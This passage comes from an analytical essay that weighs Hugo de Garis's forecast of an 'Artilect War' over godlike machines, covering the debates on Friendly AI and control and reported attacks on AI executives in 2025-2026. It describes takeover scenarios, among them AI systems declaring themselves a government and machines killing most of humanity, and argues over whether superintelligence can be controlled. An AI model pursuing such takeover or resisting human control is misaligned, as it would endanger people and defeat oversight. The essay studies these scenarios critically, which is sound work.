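Of the peaceful outcomes he considered in 2001, de Garis thought the most likely was that the Cosmists would escape and their artilects would then leave the solar system, but he doubted even this would happen. He argued that the billions of people on Earth would have far more brainpower than a small colony and would eventually build a missile that could accelerate harder than any ship with humans aboard. This argument holds only until the colony completes its first artilect. After that, the Terrans would be attacking an enemy he thought they could not beat, and leaving it alone would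 probably be safer.

Kurzweil proposed the other way out. He expects people to merge with their machines, so that humans and artilects never become separate sides. The BBC set the two men against each other in *Human v2.0*, a 50-minute program that Wellcome Collection lists as broadcast on October 24, 2006. In it, de Garis slapped his forearm to show that artilects might treat people like mosquitoes. *With Horizon, the BBC abandons science*, a scathing review in The Register (2006), cast Kurzweil as the guru of a cult. The reviewer also complained, fairly, that de Garis hardly provided balance, since he accepted Kurzweil's premise about godlike machines and disagreed only about whether they would be a good thing.

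De Garis thought that merging would prevent a war only if everyone did it at the same speed. In *The Coming Artilect War*, he described a mother who adds a grain of artilect material to her newborn's brain. The grain has so much more capacity than the brain that she has in effect killed her child and replaced it with "an artilect in human disguise". Other parents would watch their grown children change in the same way. Because the Terrans couldn't tell a Cyborgist from an ordinary person at a distance, they would become more suspicious of everyone.

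De Garis was right that people would not all upgrade at the same time, and rich countries would surely upgrade before poor ones. But the story of the baby works only if the first implants are godlike. Someone whose implant slightly improved their memory would still be recognizable, and neighbors could get used to the change before the next implant arrived. De Garis partly conceded this, writing that the outcome in which everyone becomes a cyborg was "harder to judge" than the others and that billions of people might try it after seeing their friends benefit. Many Terrans might therefore have implants themselves by the time the technology was powerful enough to frighten them.

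## How was the forecast received, and how has it fared?

The interview attracted little notice. Future Timeline reposted it in September 2012 in *Are we building Gods or Terminators?*, along with the abstract of de Garis's 2008 paper and Danaylov's list of topics. The post has no comments.

The forecast had drawn reactions for years, many of them dismissive. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of an old Wikipedia article, the AI researcher Chris Malcolm called de Garis's scenarios "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that happened to catch the media's attention. Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist, called the war a "hellish nightmare" like those in films, though he had warned in the 1990s that machines would take over. In an online discussion around the time de Garis retired, one commenter said the forecast sounded more like storytelling than inference. Another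 suspected de Garis of making a fuss about the end of the world to raise money for his machines.

The complaint about storytelling is the serious one. For the war to happen as de Garis described it, machines have to improve slowly enough for people to organize, the public has to split, the Terrans have to take power and decide to strike, and the Cosmists have to be armed and able to kill billions. If each of these six steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a 26% chance. For the sequence to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 98% likely. Such a war could start in other ways, so these figures don't settle its probability, but they show how a story can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely.

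The scholar of religion Robert Geraci took the book more seriously, though as a religious text. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared writing of this kind to Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a struggle between good and evil ends with a new and better world. The comparison fits de Garis's own view, since he expected Cosmism to work as a religion. Geraci's reading helps explain why the story has such stark camps and such a large war, but the resemblance to scripture doesn't make the argument wrong.

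Parts of the forecast reappear in later work on AI risk. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which two AI systems declare themselves the new government. A minority of humans, including employees of the company that made the robots, accept this government, and a world war follows between them and everyone else. Much of humanity dies, the side with the machines wins, and the machines later kill the survivors. Unlike in de Garis's war, powerful AI already exists and fights for one side, so the war resembles the quick victory Kurzweil predicted.

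The research group AI Impacts lists a *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, which closely matches de Garis's question of species dominance. According to this argument, humans control the world mainly because they are smarter than other animals, and machines smarter than humans could threaten them in the same way. Someone can accept this argument without expecting humans to fight one another over whether to build such machines.

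### The quarrel over Friendly AI

In August 2012, two months after the interview came out, de Garis attacked the Singularity Institute in an essay for *H+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication, calling it the "singhilarity institute." The nonprofit hoped to make *Friendly AI* possible, meaning a superintelligent machine whose goals stay good for humans even as it modifies itself. *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (33rd Square, 2012) summarized his five arguments and answered some of them.

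De Garis called his main argument "the tail wagging the dog". He thought it "intellectually contemptible" to suppose that humans could anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times smarter and keep it friendly through every change it made to itself.

The Institute, however, wanted to build a machine that would choose to stay friendly without being restrained. Its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see what he would do after taking it. A machine that cared about people would have the same reason to reject any change that made it stop caring, and greater intelligence would help it spot such changes. This is a good answer to de Garis, but it only works if engineers get the goals right the first time, because the machine would protect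 mistaken goals just as carefully.

De Garis also argued that machines near human intelligence would be too complex to understand. Engineers would have to run one to find out what it did, and if it turned out to be unfriendly, it would be too late. Part of this is wrong, because people can sometimes predict a result without being able to predict the steps. For example, they know a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even though they can't predict its moves, because they know its goal is to win. But engineers who train a large network choose only how to score it and can't be sure what goals it ends up with, so de Garis's argument is strong when applied to machines built this way. In a separate argument, he made the same point about machines bred through evolutionary engineering.

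His argument about mutations is weaker. He feared that cosmic rays would damage molecule-sized circuits and give a friendly artilect strange new goals. But a machine can keep three copies of its goals and follow the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of picking up an error between checks, the chance that two do is about three in a trillion. Random damage is also much more likely to break a machine than to give it a coherent new purpose.

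De Garis's remaining argument was that Terran politicians would never accept anyone's assurance that an artilect was safe and would outlaw such machines before anyone built one, so money spent on the Institute was wasted. 33rd Square thought this by far the weakest of the five and compared it to saying that nobody will ever clone a human because the law forbids it. The comparison is poor, because nobody is known to have cloned a human in the decades since Dolly the sheep. A stronger objection is that de Garis contradicts his own forecast, in which a few hundred Cosmists get around the ban. If they do, it matters a great deal whether anyone has worked out how to make an artilect safe.

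33rd Square concluded that Friendly AI might well be impossible but that it would be foolish not to try. The economist James Miller thought the Institute would justify its existence merely by making people aware of the danger.

The Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, later moved much closer to de Garis's view of how hard it is to make a superintelligent machine safe. Yudkowsky coauthored *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that nobody knows how to do this and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building such a machine, a Terran position in de Garis's terms. De Garis had treated the same difficulty as a reason to give up on safety research.

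### Goertzel and Yampolskiy

De Garis has a longer-running disagreement with Ben Goertzel, his former colleague in Xiamen. Both want artilects to exist, and de Garis once said that they had essentially the same vision, except that he expected violence. In 2025, they debated how soon artilects will arrive, whether the first ones could be compassionate, and whether the benefits of AI would soften opposition to it.

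The last question matters most for the war because people who depend on AI for their medicine or income have something to lose by attacking the companies that provide it. An April 2026 Stanford University report partly supports each man. According to the Associated Press article *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the report found that most people think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks but are becoming more nervous about it.

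De Garis and Goertzel met again in 2026 and discussed whether artilects would value humans enough to preserve them, as people value butterflies. People are fond of butterflies but still plow up the meadows they live in. An artilect might similarly want some humans to survive but not object to losing most of them.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written several books on the dangers of AI, apparently conducted the interview with de Garis that the Lifeboat Foundation posted in June 2026. The description doesn't name the host, but it includes links to Yampolskiy's books and instructions for booking him as a speaker. According to the foundation, de Garis was still torn between the grandeur and the danger of artilects, and he doubted that humans could guarantee control over machines that keep improving themselves. He had taken the same position on control in the 2012 quarrel.

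Yampolskiy agrees with de Garis about control. In an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared safe superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine" that must never make a mistake, however advanced it becomes and whoever tries to hack it. A machine with a 1% chance of a fatal failure each year has only a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 90%. The comparison is less persuasive if most failures are small enough to correct, or if the risk falls as engineers learn from them.

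Yampolskiy concludes that a pause would not be enough and that humanity should permanently ban general superintelligence. His position is very close to the Terran one, yet he seems to have had a friendly 90-minute conversation with the best-known Cosmist. They agree about the risk but disagree about whether it is worth taking, and de Garis expected people to kill each other over that disagreement.

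### Mainstream by 2014

De Garis expected species dominance to be a mainstream issue by 2014. Danaylov's episode page links this expectation to two films, one that de Garis was advising on and Steven Spielberg's *Robopocalypse*, about a robot uprising. Spielberg shelved *Robopocalypse* in January 2013. *Transcendence* (2014), in which anti-technology extremists shoot an AI researcher, was the film closest to de Garis's theme, but it flopped.

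The date de Garis gave was more accurate than his explanation. In 2014, the year he had named, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made the subject respectable among academics and technology executives. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that year that AI could end the human race, and newspapers were discussing whether machines would replace humanity. But de Garis had predicted that the issue would dominate global politics, and hardly anyone voted or marched over it.

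AI did become a political issue in the 2020s. In *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported that 52% of Americans were worried about AI. Most of that worry may have little to do with species dominance. In *Η εξέγερση κατά της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("The revolt against artificial intelligence"), Florou (2026) linked the American backlash largely to fear of losing jobs.

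### Threats and attacks

The most serious attack so far was on April 10, 2026. At about four in the morning, according to the Associated Press, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, setting fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with two counts of attempted murder and other crimes, and he pleaded not guilty.

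Police said he was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction". Local News Matters reported that the document was titled "Your Last Warning", called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. If the allegations are true, this was an attempt to assassinate the head of a brain-building company for the reason de Garis gave, and it came decades before he expected the war. In *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), ABC7 San Francisco reported that new details about the suspect's mental health emerged at a July hearing.

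Five months earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors because of a threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. A message on the company's internal chat, quoted in the *WIRED* report *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, warned that he had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) identifies him as a cofounder of the group who had allegedly assaulted another of its leaders during a dispute in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

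*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, described other incidents. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into the lobby of Anthropic, another leading AI company, and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". He said he wanted to warn someone. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for something he believed the company had stolen.

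In September, about ten people smashed the windows of a building at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Vandals also damaged a nearby AI company's building, and someone sprayed "burn the data centers" on a wall, as Wilkins reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026).

Some threats are much less serious. In December, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he would blow up the company's headquarters. He was apparently joking because Claude's answers had annoyed him, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

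De Garis deserves some credit for expecting violence of this kind, but the prediction was not difficult. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had already killed three people and maimed others, including a computer scientist, in a bombing campaign against modern technology from 1978 to 1995. In a large population, somebody will probably attack the leaders of any technology that frightens people, but a war also requires organizations willing to fight it.

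So far, the organizations have rejected violence. Goldman reported that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on the public forum of Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of dangerous frontier AI. The group told Goldman he had never been a member. When he asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, the group told him it would, and he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack. Police looked for a possible accomplice, but Maxwell, in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026), described her only as a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout.

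People who study these movements disagree about what drives the violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher quoted by Goldman, blames activists who keep saying that extinction is near, because anxious young followers may act on it. If she is right, de Garis's lectures could have helped bring about what he predicted. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks ignoring people's fears is more dangerous. He points out that the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reported a related concern that describing AI as inevitable makes people desperate.

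These explanations are compatible. Someone who believes both that AI will kill everyone and that no vote or protest can stop it has a stronger motive for violence than someone who believes only one. De Garis's forecast supports both beliefs, at least for a reader who accepts that the Cosmists will eventually win.

The companies have responded with guards and surveillance. Florou described sharply rising security costs, and Krištopaitytė reported that Anthropic was developing a system to track anti-AI activism. De Garis expected the Cosmists to watch the Terrans too, but also to build weapons. Bodyguards protect executives without endangering protesters, so they are much less likely than weapons to start an arms race. Surveillance could make activists more hostile, particularly if it extends to peaceful ones.

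### Local disputes and the missing camps

Much of the opposition to AI in the United States is local opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. Opponents commonly complain about utility bills and water use. Wilkins reported that by mid-August 2026 the opposition threatened about $130 billion of data-center investment.

In the online discussion around the time of de Garis's retirement, one skeptic called the war "silly" because Luddites never had much power. He expected larger green movements and demands to tax the people who got rich from technology. The data-center disputes fit his forecast much better than de Garis's. A town can settle a dispute over water or electricity by moving a building, charging its owner more or refusing a permit, without deciding whether humans should remain the dominant species.

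Local politics can still turn hostile, and police have arrested scores of Americans who protested or defied officials at local meetings, according to Wilkins. But people who stop a project through a permit hearing have a reason to keep using hearings.

The builders have not all behaved like Cosmists either. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that warned of the dangers of advanced AI and asked for the freedom to raise concerns in public. De Garis had expected worried researchers to resign and leave the laboratories to the believers, but some of the signers still worked there. The Associated Press reported that Altman, hours after the attack on his home, wrote that fear about AI was "justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. An executive has obvious reasons to say this, but someone determined to build a god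 whatever the consequences would be unlikely to concede that the fear was justified.

Some people fit the Terran description. Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI's American sister organization, has held up a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". But when she heard about the attack on Altman's home, she was traveling to Washington to lobby Congress, and she told Goldman that she wanted "democratic change through democratic means". She had already expelled Stop AI's founders from her movement because they wanted to break the law, though their plan at that time was civil disobedience. Most other opponents want jobs, cheaper electricity or proof of safety, and many of them might accept very intelligent machines on the right terms.

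De Garis also held that a war needs about five years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the intelligence explosion. He expected that period to start in 2030 or later. If it started with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the five years end in November 2027. On his account, there would be no Artilect War if the explosion came before then. Slower progress would leave time for the camps he predicted to form, and also for governments to reach the settlement he thought impossible.
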